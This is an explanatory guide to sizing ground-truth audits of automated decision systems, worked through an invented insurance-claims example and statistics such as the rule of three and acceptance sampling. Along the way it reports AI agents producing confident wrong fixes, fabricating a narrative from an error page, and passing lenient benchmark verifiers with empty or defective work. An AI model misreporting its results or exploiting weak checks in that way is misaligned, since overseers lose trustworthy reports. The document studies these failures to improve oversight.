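# Budgeting ground-truth spot checks for automated decision systems whose errors surface late

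## Why automated decisions can be wrong for months without anyone noticing

An automated decision system is software that decides cases people used to decide one at a time. It approves or refuses claims, flags card payments as suspicious, answers customers, or carries out tasks as an agent. Its operator can see at once whether the system ran, but may not learn for months, or ever, whether it decided correctly. A spot check, also called an audit, means paying to establish the correct answer for a decision the system has already made. Checking every decision usually costs too much, so operators check a share of them (the audit rate) and have to work out what they can conclude from that share.

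In October 2026, shortly before the US midterm elections, outside researchers commissioned by the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good ran a check of this kind on seven AI chatbots. They asked the chatbots questions taken word for word from Google's autocomplete suggestions. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) reports that 13.9% of the answers on voting logistics were outdated or inaccurate on a stated fact, and that 5.9% could have misled a voter, for instance into missing a deadline. About a third of Claude's answers on voting contained wrong or old information, compared with a quarter of Copilot's and a tenth of ChatGPT's.

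McQue (2026) covered the test for NPR in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of the NPR story, *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), Anthropic objected that part of the test used its developer interface, where some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive. The nonprofit said it had also checked the web version and found the answers comparable. Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's election answers.

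One wrong answer gave voter registration deadlines for a Michigan congressional district that were later than the real ones. A voter who relied on it would have had no reason to complain that day, so the company would have had no reason to check the answer.

Practitioners call the correct answer for a case its label, or ground truth. It can come from the best available review or from the outcome itself. A delayed label arrives on its own, but long after the decision. Solozobov (2026), in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, calls this delay the "blind period" and says it lasts days or weeks for card fraud (customers have to notice the charge first), months to years for insurance claims, and years for some clinical predictions.

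A silent error is a wrong decision that triggers no complaint, exception or warning when the system makes it. A confident error is one the system made with high confidence. An error is often both, because confident errors all skip review if an operator sends only low-confidence cases to a person.

### Why the usual warning signs stay quiet

Operators mostly monitor what is easy to check, such as whether the job finished, whether the inputs look normal, the system's confidence scores and whether anyone complains.

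Whether an automated system finishes a task is a poor guide to whether it got the task right. In *Confident and Wrong*, Mehta (2026) gave coding agents five attempts at each of 50 real software bugs and ran the projects' own tests on the results. GPT-5 submitted a repair on every attempt, and 44% of the repairs fixed the bug. On 19 of the 50 bugs, all five repairs failed. The failed repairs also closely resembled one another, so an operator who reran the agent to check its consistency would have been reassured. GPT-5 is now old and the 44% is of little use as a current figure, but a stronger model can fail in the same way.

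Errors can also start upstream, in the data a system receives. In the experiments of *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026), a data source failed without returning an error, and unguarded agents reported a wrong count in 74% of the affected runs. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) describes a similar failure in a personal-assistant agent in daily use. A logging bug saved an error page in place of news items, and the language model wrote the user a fluent analysis of a platform crisis that had never happened. Wu documented 22 silent failures in eight weeks, lasting from 13 hours to 60 days. The system had 4,286 automated tests, yet a person reading the output caught roughly 70% of the failures. These figures come from one small system, described by the man who runs it, and the durations probably understate how long silent failures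 last, because the study could not include any that were still unnoticed when it ended.

Where labels are slow, the standard remedy is to monitor the inputs, because a system sometimes makes more errors when this month's cases look different from last month's. Cao (2026), in *The First-Order Value of Free Covariates in Budgeted Risk Monitoring*, took an income-prediction model from California to two other places whose inputs differed from California's by a similar amount, so an alarm on inputs alone would have treated them alike. The error rate fell from 17.1% in California to 14.9% in Washington, DC, but rose to 27.8% in South Dakota.

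The opposite failure, in which the right answers change but the inputs don't, is worse. Suppose an insurer's policy terms change on 1 June and nobody updates the system. The same kinds of claims keep coming in, so the inputs look ordinary, but the system is applying the old terms. Solozobov simulated this kind of failure with about 590,000 card transactions. Monitors that used no labels caught every change that altered the inputs, but missed the change that altered only which transactions were fraudulent. More unlabeled data would not have helped, because the inputs contained no information about that change. Four years earlier, *MLDemon* (Ginart, Zhang and Zou, 2022) had noted that a policy of buying labels only when the inputs look odd can therefore fail silently.

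Confidence scores have a related weakness. One common technique estimates accuracy from the system's own stated probabilities, which works while those probabilities match how often the system is right. Solozobov points out that they tend to become unreliable when the world changes, and that the accuracy estimate is then usually too high. *Your firm's review process runs on a signal AI doesn't send* (Farrell, 2026) describes a similar problem in accounting, where reviewers used to look where the work seemed shaky, but AI output looks excellent everywhere.

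The remaining way to notice errors is through complaints. *'I just wanted to give up'* (Pradhan, Liss and Wells, 2026) describes a Michigan woman whom the state's benefits system wrongly denied Medicaid, the public health insurance programme, in 2025. Although she was a former bank manager who described herself as tech-savvy, she needed months of pushback to get the mistake reversed. Staff can also report errors. *As the VA leans on automation, errors in veterans’ claims soar* (Hogan, 2026) reports that employees of the US Department of Veterans Affairs said an automated claims tool makes mistakes that can delay or deny benefits. But complaints come from people who lost something and had the stamina to fight, and someone whose claim the system wrongly approved will rarely complain.

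### An invented claims system

The example below is invented, numbers included. An insurer's system decides claims without a person looking at them first.

| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Claims decided | 10,000 a week |
| Cost of one spot check | $40 |
| Average loss from a wrong decision | $500 |
| Time until the outcome is known | 13 weeks |
| Ordinary error rate | 0.5%, or 50 wrong decisions a week |
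| Tolerated error rate | 1%, or 100 a week |
| Feared error rate after a fault | 3%, or 300 a week |

The tolerated error rate is the highest rate at which the insurer would let the system run unchanged. The feared rate is the rate it expects after a failure, such as the missed change in policy terms.

Suppose the fault happens and nobody checks anything. The system makes 250 more wrong decisions a week than usual. Over 13 weeks that is 3,250 extra wrong decisions, which at $500 each cost about $1.6 million. The outcomes of the first faulty week come in only then. They make the fault obvious almost immediately, because the insurer sees 300 errors where it expected 50.

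Checking every claim would cost the insurer $400,000 a week, which is more than it loses ordinarily ($25,000 a week) or during the fault ($150,000). So it will check only some claims, and it has to decide what those checks are for.

### Where correct answers come from

The insurer can get a label by paying a qualified person to review the claim again. This is the only source of labels that works within days on any decision the insurer chooses, so it is the natural basis for measuring the error rate. However, the label is only as accurate as the review. Cheaper substitutes exist, such as having a language model extract the answer from later paperwork, but *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026), a literature review, warns that these introduce their own errors.

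An operator can also wait for real outcomes to show whether its decisions were right. Outcomes cost nothing extra, arrive in bulk and are often closer to the truth than a reviewer's opinion, but they come too late to stop a fault early. *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) tested an accuracy alarm on a simulated mental-health classifier that was getting worse. With instant labels, the alarm went off soon after the decline began, but with labels a month late, it never went off during the simulation. The delay took up 18 of the simulation's 20 steps, so the result follows largely from the setup, but an operator whose outcomes arrive slowly has the same problem. Some outcomes never arrive, typically those of refused cases. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) discusses a way of classifying systems by whether labels arrive immediately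 or late, and for all cases or only some. A lender that never sees how refused applicants would have repaid faces the difficult combination of labels that arrive late and cover only some cases.

The third source is a planted case, or canary input, which is a case with a known correct answer inserted into the normal flow to see how the system handles it. The insurer writes a claim that the new policy terms plainly exclude, submits it, and knows the same day whether the system applies the new terms. A planted case can expose a specific fault quickly, but it cannot give the error rate on real claims, because the insurer chose what to plant and left out any faults it didn't imagine.

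The chatbot test has the same limit. Its questions came from popular searches about closely contested races, so the 13.9% applies only to the answers to those questions. The share of real voters who received a wrong answer could be higher or lower.

### What the budget is for

A team that audits 1% of decisions may be trying to measure the error rate, detect a rise in it, or find decisions that need correcting. These goals call for different checks, and a team that sets its budget without specifying the goal will probably serve at least one of them poorly.

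The insurer needs a fair sample to estimate the rate, and it can pool several months of checks if the system has been stable. To detect a rise in the rate, it needs a steady supply of recent labels. An audit of 5,000 claims every January gives a very good estimate for that month, but it cannot detect a fault that starts in February until the next audit.

Ginart and colleagues distinguish estimating a system's error rate from deciding only whether that rate is above or below a limit, and they penalize mistakes differently in each. Any inaccuracy counts when the task is estimation, but an inaccurate estimate counts against a threshold decision only if it falls on the wrong side of the limit. Threshold decisions therefore need fewer labels when the system is far from its limit.

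Random checks find few of the individual wrong decisions. If the insurer checks 100 random claims during a faulty week, it will find about three of the 300 wrong ones, leaving roughly 297 uncorrected. Correcting those means finding the cause and reviewing every claim it affected. In ordinary weeks, random checking is a poor way to recover money, since finding one $500 mistake takes an average of 200 checks, which cost $8,000. That $8,000 pays for information about the claims the insurer didn't check.

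### Sampling, confidence and alarms

How much the insurer learns about its overall error rate depends on how it picks the claims to check. In probability sampling, it picks them at random, and every decision has a known, non-zero probability of selection. The probabilities may differ between groups of claims, as long as the insurer adjusts for them afterwards. If reviewers instead pull the claims that look suspicious, they will find more errors per check but learn very little about the overall rate.

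A second election test, *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026), graded six chatbots against full reference answers written beforehand and found 12% of the English answers to ordinary voter questions outdated or inaccurate. It deliberately chose its ten states, partly for recent rule changes, lawsuits and past controversy, where chatbots are most likely to be out of date, and it warns against treating the result as typical of the country. The result may therefore be close to the 13.9% only by coincidence.

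Even a fair sample can misstate the error rate by chance. Say the insurer checks 1,000 random claims and finds five wrong. Its best estimate of the error rate is 0.5%, and a standard calculation at the 95% confidence level gives a range of about 0.2% to 1.2%. The 95% means that if the insurer repeated the check many times, at least 95% of the resulting ranges would contain the true rate. It is unrelated to any confidence score the system gives a decision. Because this range extends above the tolerated rate of 1%, the insurer has spent $40,000 and still can't rule out that the system is over its limit.

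Alarms involve a trade-off between false alarms and detection delay. A false alarm is one raised while the error rate is still within the tolerated rate. Detection delay is the time, or the number of decisions, between a rise in the error rate and the alarm. Part of the delay is waiting for the next check. Cao notes that with one check per 100 cases, a change just after a check goes 99 cases without a new label. That wait is negligible for a system that decides 10,000 claims a week, but it is most of a month for one that decides 100 cases a month. The rest of the delay is the time needed to find enough errors to show convincingly that the rate has risen.

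Suppose the insurer checks 100 random claims a week, for $4,000. If it raises the alarm at a single error, it will catch the 3% fault in the first week about 95% of the time, but it will also raise a false alarm in 39% of ordinary weeks, and people will soon stop responding. If it waits for three errors in one week, false alarms fall to about one ordinary week in 70, but the chance of catching the fault in any given week falls to 58%. The alarm then takes a little under two weeks on average, and two weeks of the fault cost about $250,000 in extra losses.

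## Getting a label that can be trusted

The alarm figures in the insurer's example were calculated as if reviewers were always right. If reviewers instead catch 90% of wrong decisions and wrongly fault 2% of correct ones, an alarm set at three errors in 100 claims goes off in 44% of ordinary weeks, up from about 1.4%. The insurer would probably blame the system, although most of the reported errors would be reviewers' mistakes.

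### What counts as wrong

Reviewers need a written definition of an error before anyone draws the sample. Without one, each reviewer supplies their own, and the team may end up adjusting the definition to fit what it finds. The insurer's definition might look like this:

| Finding | Example | Counts toward the error rate? |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outcome | The system pays an excluded claim or refuses a valid one | Yes |
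| Wrong amount | The payment is off by more than $50 | Yes |
| Wrongly closed | The system closes a claim over a "missing" document that is in the file | Yes |
| Harmless flaw | The letter cites the wrong clause but the payment is right | No, but reviewers record it |
| Cannot tell | The file lacks the evidence needed to decide | Reported separately |

The last row matters because unsettled claims can make it unclear whether the error rate is tolerable. If reviewers find five errors in 1,000 claims and can't settle another ten, the sample's error rate is between 0.5% and 1.5%, so it could be above or below the tolerated rate of 1%.

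Each counted error also needs a severity class, such as under $100, $100 to $5,000, or anything larger or hard to reverse. Otherwise a steady error rate could hide a shift from small mistakes to large ones.

The definition must also state which version of the rules applies. Suppose the policy terms change on 1 June, and the system decides a claim on 5 June for damage that happened on 28 May. If cover depends on the date of the damage, the old terms apply, and a reviewer who uses the new ones will mark a correct decision as wrong. Late evidence causes a similar problem, because a decision can be right on the file as it stood and still lead to a wrong payment if a document arrives the following week. The insurer should choose whether its error rate counts decisions that were wrong on the file, which measures the system's performance, or payments that turned out wrong, which relates to its losses,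 and record the other separately. Insurance Thought Leadership's *Why Human Audits of AI Decisions Fail* recommends that auditors know which model version produced each recommendation and what information the system and the reviewer had.

A definition can also leave out the errors that matter. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied their company's ordering agent for a Singapore coffee brand. An automatic judge scored its conversations on intent, brand voice and personalization. Human reviewers found 30 recurring kinds of defect, and half were in areas the judge had no category for, such as tracking the customer's cart. The judge often flagged these problems anyway, but of its 114 notes about faulty carts or order confirmations, 113 were filed under "brand voice". An "other" category would help, provided somebody reads the notes filed there.

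### Which decisions go on the list

A sample can represent only the list it comes from. If the insurer samples from its payments file, it will never find a wrongful refusal, however many claims it checks. Claims that the system closed without action are even easier to miss, since they may leave neither a payment nor a refusal letter. A spot check may be the insurer's only way to get a label for either kind of case.

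The safest starting point is the list of claims received. Each claim should appear once, along with what the system did about it, even if it did nothing, and the total should match the week's intake.

Inaction is also hard to grade. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Veritas*, examined the official checks of τ²-bench, a test of customer-service agents. On 24 airline tasks, the reference solution changed nothing in the airline's database. On 23 of those, an agent that did nothing got full marks because the check covered only the database. An insurer can make the same mistake if it checks only whether a closed claim correctly led to no payment, so reviewers have to ask whether closing the claim was right.

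### Hiding the system's answer

People who see a machine's answer tend to follow it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms, each shown with a suggested rating that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists' accuracy fell less, from 82% to 46%. The product was simulated and wrong unusually often, so these exact figures probably won't carry over to claims work.

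Doctors checking AI-drafted messages to patients also often missed errors. Biro and colleagues gave 20 primary care physicians 18 drafts, four of which contained errors. According to epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025), the physicians sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts unedited, and 13 to 15 of the 20 failed to address the errors adequately.

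How often reviewers catch an error depends heavily on the kind of error. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 online workers to check figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company emissions reports. The workers corrected 82% of misspelled numbers and about 77% of numbers taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that required applying the written rules to spot. The 31% figure is worrying because claims review consists largely of applying written rules, although professional claims reviewers should do better than online workers with a short tutorial.

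Beck and colleagues also found that workers made fewer corrections when they had to supply the right value themselves. A bonus for accuracy made no clear difference. Workers with favorable views of AI missed more errors. Every worker saw the AI's answer, so the experiment couldn't measure how much blind review would have helped.

Blind review still seems the right default, since a reviewer can't defer to an answer they haven't seen. The insurer copies the file as it stood just before the decision and removes the decision, the confidence score and any letter that reveals either. The reviewer then decides the claim from scratch, and someone else compares the two results. This takes longer than looking over a finished decision, and the $40 has to cover the extra time.

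*Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) used human labels to test an automatic judge, but the labeling form showed labelers the judge's verdict. The paper acknowledges that this biases the labels toward the judge's verdicts.

A reviewer has to read a chatbot's answer to grade it, so this kind of review can't be fully blind. The next best option is to write the correct answer before reading the chatbot's, as in the second election test. Long records of an agent's actions are even harder to grade, since the mistake may be in a step and not in the result.

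### Why reviewers miss rare errors

People miss things that seldom appear, even when they haven't seen a machine's answer. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, analyzed an experiment in which students classified images of white blood cells as cancerous or healthy. When 10% of the images showed cancerous cells, the students missed 51% of those images on average. Taking majority votes raised the miss rate slightly. If each reviewer is more likely than not to miss an error, a majority is even more likely to miss it.

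The low-prevalence effect is well established, though its size in an office audit is uncertain. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people became much more inclined to answer "absent", by about 1.8 standard deviations, but their ability to tell targets from non-targets did not reliably change. The shift was larger when people learned after every answer whether they were right. Auditors rarely get feedback that quickly, so laboratory results may overstate the effect on them. Smaller studies also reported larger effects, a possible sign of publication bias, and few studies tested prevalence below 1%, while the insurer's ordinary rate is 0.5%.

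Mind wandering may explain much of the prevalence effect, people's tendency to miss targets more often when they are rare. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for a letter T among Ls and regularly asked them whether their minds had wandered. In most of the analyses, mind wandering could account for most of the effect.

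Methods that help people catch rare targets tend to increase false alarms too. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts by Wolfe and colleagues to reduce how often people miss rare targets. Only one improved detection, by giving people short bursts of frequent targets with feedback, and it also raised false alarms. Epping and colleagues found the same trade-off in a field experiment with 290 people on a medical labeling platform. One image in five showed a cancerous cell, and the platform mixed in practice images with known answers. When half of the practice images showed cancerous cells, people missed fewer cancerous cells in the real work but raised more false alarms.

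Asking people for probabilities instead of yes or no worked better. Epping and colleagues averaged nine answers per image and corrected the averages using the images with known answers. This cut misses from 28% with yes-or-no votes to around 9%, and the false alarm rate was only about 3%. Nine reviews per claim would cost the insurer $360, so it could hardly do this for every check.

Blind review may also help here. Reviewers who decide claims afresh choose between paying and refusing, which are both common answers, rather than checking finished decisions for the one in 200 that is wrong. I know of no direct test of this, and reviewers could still miss a rarely used exclusion.

 

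### Second reviews and adjudication

The insurer can find out how reliable its reviewers are by sending a random tenth of the checked claims to a second reviewer who sees neither the system's decision nor the first review. At 100 checks a week, this adds $400 a week.

Raw agreement between the two is a poor measure when errors are rare. A reviewer who approves everything without reading it will agree with a careful colleague nearly all the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by comparing the observed agreement with the agreement expected by chance:

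kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa measures how far two labelers' agreement exceeds chance. It equals 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. In *Catching One in Five*, two people independently labeled 80 conversations with an ordering agent and agreed on 72, or 90%. Chance alone would have produced 74% agreement, so kappa was 0.61. One person flagged 15 conversations and the other flagged nine. In seven of the eight disagreements, one of them had missed a real defect.

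Assume the insurer's true error rate is 0.5%, and that two reviewers each catch 90% of errors and wrongly fault 2% of correct decisions. If their mistakes are independent, they will agree on 96% of claims, but kappa will be only 0.16. When one reports an error, the other will report it too only 18% of the time. This last figure is probably the most useful of the three, because it shows that most reported errors may be false.

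An adjudicator, usually someone more senior, settles the disagreements. The adjudicator should see the competing answers without knowing which came from the system. Some disputes will be about the definition itself. The insurer should then clarify the definition and relabel the earlier cases that the change affects.

### What imperfect review does to the error rate

In a random sample of 1,000 claims with a true error rate of 0.5%, five decisions are wrong, and reviewers catch 4.5 of them on average. They also wrongly fault 2% of the 995 correct decisions, or 19.9. In total, they report 24.4 errors, a rate of about 2.4%.

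| True error rate | Reported error rate | Share of reported errors that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 2.4% | 18% |
| 1% | 2.9% | 31% |
| 3% | 4.6% | 58% |

The reported rate is nearly five times the true one in ordinary weeks, and the feared sixfold rise looks like less than a doubling.

If the insurer knows how often its reviewers err, it can work backwards. Let s be the share of wrong decisions that reviewers catch (their sensitivity) and f the share of correct decisions that they wrongly fault (one minus their specificity). Then:

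reported rate = s × true rate + f × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives the Rogan–Gladen correction, which two epidemiologists published in 1978 for medical screening tests and which *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives for automatic judges:

true rate = (reported rate − f) / (s − f)

With the insurer's numbers, this is (2.44% − 2%) / (90% − 2%), which is 0.5%, as it should be.

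The numerator subtracts two similar numbers, so a small mistake in f causes a large error in the result. If the insurer assumes f is 1.5%, the corrected error rate is 1.06%, above the tolerated rate. If it assumes 2.5%, the corrected rate is slightly below zero. Estimating f to within a quarter of a percentage point would take about 12,000 reviews of decisions known to be correct. A mistake in s matters much less. Assuming 80% instead of 90% raises the corrected rate only from 0.5% to 0.56%.

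Even if the insurer knew both rates exactly, it would need about six times as many checks to estimate the error rate as precisely as it could with perfect reviewers.

Published corrections have the same problem. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) tested an automatic classifier on 94 negative cases and found three false positives, giving an estimated f of 3.2%. The paper sets the corrected rate to zero whenever the reported rate is below that estimate. But three false positives in 94 cases are compatible with an f from roughly 1% to 9%. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, one estimate of specificity was based on three labels, and three of the four corrected rates were negative.

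The correction also becomes unstable when s and f are close together, as *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes. This happens at any error rate if the reviewer is barely better than chance. An insurer should report the corrected rate with the confidence interval provided in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025).

At low error rates, it is usually better to remove false error reports than to correct for them afterwards. The insurer can send every reported error to a second blind reviewer and count only the errors that both reviewers report. For 1,000 claims, this means about 24 extra reviews, which add just under $1,000 to the $40,000 cost of the first reviews. If the reviewers' mistakes are independent, the reported rate falls from 2.4% to about 0.45%. Mixing in some unflagged claims keeps the second reviewer from guessing why a claim was sent.

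The pair catches only 81% of real errors, and two reviewers who misread the policy in the same way will confirm each other's mistake. Double review also can't measure the catch rate well, because 100 random claims contain an average of only 0.5 wrong decisions. Planted cases are a more practical way to measure it.

### Automatic graders are reviewers too

Many operators have a language model grade another system's decisions. These operators need to know the grader's own s and f.

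Studies often measure how many errors a reviewer catches but not how many false positives it produces. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best AI reviewer caught 71 and the worst 30, while together they caught 93. Litvak had created the seven that they all missed by deleting information from a paper. He did not measure false positives, so his results don't show how these reviewers would perform where errors are rare.

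*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) found a similar weakness in detecting omissions from clinical notes. Five kinds of remedy, including rewording the prompt and taking several votes, failed to restore usable detection. Omissions matter in claims too, for example when the system ignores a document that would have changed its decision.

A review's thoroughness also depends on how much checking the operator funds. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), an AI reviewer checked financial summaries against company filings. It caught none of the planted defects with no lookups, 32% with one, 48% with three and all of them with nine.

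The Rogan–Gladen formula can't correct the error rate from a grader that reports no errors, because it then gives an estimate of zero or less, whatever the true rate. In one batch of 100 conversations, the ordering agent's automatic release check flagged none, while human reviewers found 23 defects. The check failed a conversation only for crashing or breaking a few fixed rules, and nobody had connected it to the judge that was detecting the problems.

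The *Veritas* audit, published in November 2026, examined the official verifiers of six benchmarks for AI agents. These verifiers are the programs or models that decide whether an agent has completed a test task, and researchers treat their verdicts as ground truth. Zhang, Bai and colleagues ran the verifiers on work whose quality they could establish separately, such as model solutions, empty attempts, near misses and correct answers in different words. They counted a defect only when they had confirmed it by running an actual example through the verifier.

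| Benchmark | Tasks audited | Confirmed defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agents' Last Exam | 82 | 27 tasks accept wrong work or reject correct work |
| τ²-bench | 146 | 33 accept a near miss; on 24 more, an empty attempt passes the database check |
| DeepSWE | 106 | 36 give full marks to a solution with a piece missing |
| MCP-Atlas | 500 | 72 change verdict on identical input; 47 reject a correct paraphrase |
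| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 66 | 6 accept a defective output |
| TB-Science 0.1 | 70 | 3 accept a defective output |

MCP-Atlas uses a single language model to judge all 500 tasks. When the model received the same input twice, at the setting meant to make its output most repeatable, its verdict changed on 72 tasks (14%). Its instructions allowed answers to be up to 5% off, but it failed answers that were 4% off on 100 tasks and passed answers that were 6% off on 40.

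Most of the defects across the six benchmarks made the verifiers too lenient. One verifier in Agents' Last Exam compared only five totals, so it gave full marks to work that assigned every transaction to "unknown customer". These counts are of tasks whose verifier can go wrong, so the share of wrong verdicts in normal use could be much lower. Still, experts built these verifiers for tasks with known solutions, and an insurer's own grader is unlikely to be better.

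The insurer can run similar tests on its own grader by submitting the same claim twice, rewording a correct decision, and changing a payment to just inside or outside the permitted margin. It should then measure s and f against blind human labels, and again whenever the grader's model or instructions change. A grader that passes can help the insurer get more from its label budget, but the insurer still needs some human labels every week, because the correction assumes that s and f stay constant and a new fault can change them. For example, if neither the system nor the grader has been given the new policy terms, the grader will approve the claims that the system is getting wrong.

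## How many random checks are enough

Assume for now that the insurer's reviews are always right. The insurer might choose to review a percentage of claims, and 1% would give it 100 reviews a week. If the system has the feared error rate of 3%, the chance that all 100 reviewed decisions are correct is 0.97^100, or about 5%.

The same 1% audit rate gives insurers of different sizes very different protection. A smaller insurer that decides 1,000 claims a week will check ten, and at the same 3% error rate, those ten will contain no error 74% of the time. An insurer that decides a million claims a week will check 10,000 of them for $400,000, far more than it needs to notice a 3% error rate.

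The size of the pool hardly matters if the number of checks stays fixed. The chance that 100 random checks miss a 3% error rate entirely is 4.7% in a pool of 10,000 claims and 4.8% in a pool of a million. Checking a fixed percentage is a mistake because the chance of missing errors then depends heavily on the size of the pool. *Acceptance Sampling*, a chapter of the textbook *Statistical Quality Control*, describes how factories once inspected a fixed percentage of each delivery and accepted it if the sample had no defects. With a 10% sample, a delivery with 4% defective parts passed 81% of the time if it held 50 parts, but less than 2% of the time if it held 1,000, so suppliers of poor parts had good reason to send them in small deliveries.

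The insurer's 100 checks are enough to make a 3% error rate visible, but they separate lower rates badly:

| True error rate | Chance of no errors in 100 checks |
|---|---|
| 0.5% | 61% |
| 1% | 37% |
| 3% | 5% |

A clean sample of 100 is good evidence against the feared rate and weak evidence that the system is within its 1% limit.

### How many clean checks rule out an error rate

The insurer can work out how many clean checks would be convincing. If the true error rate is p, each random claim is correct with probability 1 − p, and n of them are all correct with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The insurer wants this probability to be no more than 5% when the error rate is at the limit. Setting it equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives:

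n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

For a limit of 1%, this comes to 298.1, so the insurer needs 299 clean checks.

| Error rate to rule out | Clean checks needed (95% confidence) | Cost at $40 each |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 99 | $3,960 |
| 1% | 299 | $11,960 |
| 0.5% | 598 | $23,920 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | $119,800 |

A simpler formula, n ≈ 3/p, gives nearly the same answers when p is small, because the logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3 and the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p. Equivalently, n clean checks put the upper limit on the error rate at about 3/n. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) urged surgeons to remember this "rule of three" when a colleague reports no complications. After 30 operations without complications, a surgeon can rule out only complication rates above about 10%.

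The same arithmetic applies to safety tests of AI models. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculated that a model that gave no harmful answers to 520 test prompts could still have a harmful-answer rate of up to 0.57%, or one in 174. If its true rate were 0.1%, it would give no harmful answers in a 520-prompt test 59% of the time. The bound applies only to prompts like those in the test.

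If reviewers miss some errors, they need to do more checks. When they catch a share s of wrong decisions, s × p replaces p in the formula, so with a 90% catch rate the insurer needs 332 clean checks instead of 299. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) uses this adjustment to plan checks of AI agents' test records. Ruling out a 5% rate of flawed records takes 59 clean checks by a perfect reviewer, about 75 by people who catch 80% of the flaws, and about 120 by an automatic scanner that catches half.

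Reviewers who fault correct decisions are a bigger obstacle. If they fault 2% of correct decisions, as assumed earlier for the insurer's reviewers, a perfect system has only a 0.2% chance of completing 299 reviews without a reported error, so a zero-error test is useless unless someone confirms that each reported error is real.

Testing several things at once also takes more checks. Suppose the insurer has ten product lines and wants to show that each has an error rate below 1%. If all ten rates were actually 1%, the chance that at least one line would pass a 299-check test is 40%. *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (2026) addresses this by dividing the permitted 5% chance of a false pass among the tests. With 0.5% for each, every product line needs 528 checks with no errors, and the total cost is about $211,000. The number of checks per line rises slowly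 as lines are added, but each line needs its own sample.

### Why zero errors is usually the wrong standard

The insurer's system normally has an error rate of 0.5%, half the tolerated rate. The chance of finding no errors in 299 checks is 22%, so the system would fail the test 78% of the time. If failing meant switching the system off, the insurer would usually switch off a system that was working acceptably. A manager who knew this might explain errors away so that the system passed.

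If the insurer checks fewer claims and still allows no errors, it will fail fewer good systems but pass more bad ones. It can reduce both kinds of mistake only by checking more claims and allowing some errors.

In *A Method of Sampling Inspection*, Bell Telephone Laboratories engineers Dodge and Romig (1929) treated the question "How Much Inspection?" as a matter of cost. Their method, acceptance sampling, uses a sample size n and an acceptance number c. An inspector checks n items from a delivery and accepts it if they contain c defects or fewer. If they contain more, somebody inspects the rest of the delivery.

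Such a plan can go wrong in two ways. The producer's risk is the chance of failing a delivery of acceptable quality, and the consumer's risk is the chance of passing a delivery whose quality is at a stated bad level. The names come from a factory and its customer, but the insurer bears both risks because it pays for both needless investigations and missed faults. *Attribute Sampling Plans*, a textbook chapter that also covers billing records and other office work, gives 5% as the customary producer's risk and 10% as the customary consumer's risk. An operator whose errors are very costly may want a smaller consumer's risk.

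To choose a plan, the insurer names an error rate it wants to pass and one it wants to fail. It wants the ordinary 0.5% to pass at least 95% of the time and the feared 3% to pass no more than 10% of the time. For a sample that is a small part of the pool, the chance of passing is the binomial probability of c errors or fewer:

P(pass) = Σ C(n, d) × pᵈ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵈ, summed over d = 0, 1, …, c

Here C(n, d) is the number of ways to choose which d of the n claims are wrong. No simple formula gives n and c, but you can use a spreadsheet to find the smallest sample that keeps the consumer's risk at 10% for c = 0, 1, 2 and so on.

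| Errors allowed (c) | Checks (n) | Cost | Chance of failing a 0.5% system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76 | $3,040 | 32% |
| 1 | 129 | $5,160 | 14% |
| 2 | 176 | $7,040 | 6% |
| 3 | 221 | $8,840 | 3% |

All four plans pass a system with a 3% error rate about 10% of the time. The plan with 221 checks and three allowed errors is the cheapest that also keeps the producer's risk within the 5% limit. It costs the insurer $5,800 more than the plan that allows no errors, but it cuts false failures from about one test in three to one in 39.

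Dodge and Romig (1941) described a very similar case in *Single Sampling and Double Sampling Inspection Tables*, with a normal defect rate of 0.45%, a bad rate of 3% and deliveries of 1,000 pieces. Their plan that allowed no defects wrongly failed 28.7% of normal deliveries. They preferred a sample of 170 pieces with two defects allowed, which failed 4.2%, because it required the least total inspection, including the full inspection of failed deliveries.

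### Reading the whole curve

A plan's operating characteristic curve gives the chance that a system passes at every possible true error rate, and the two chosen error rates are two points on that curve. The table below compares the plan with the 299-check zero-error test.

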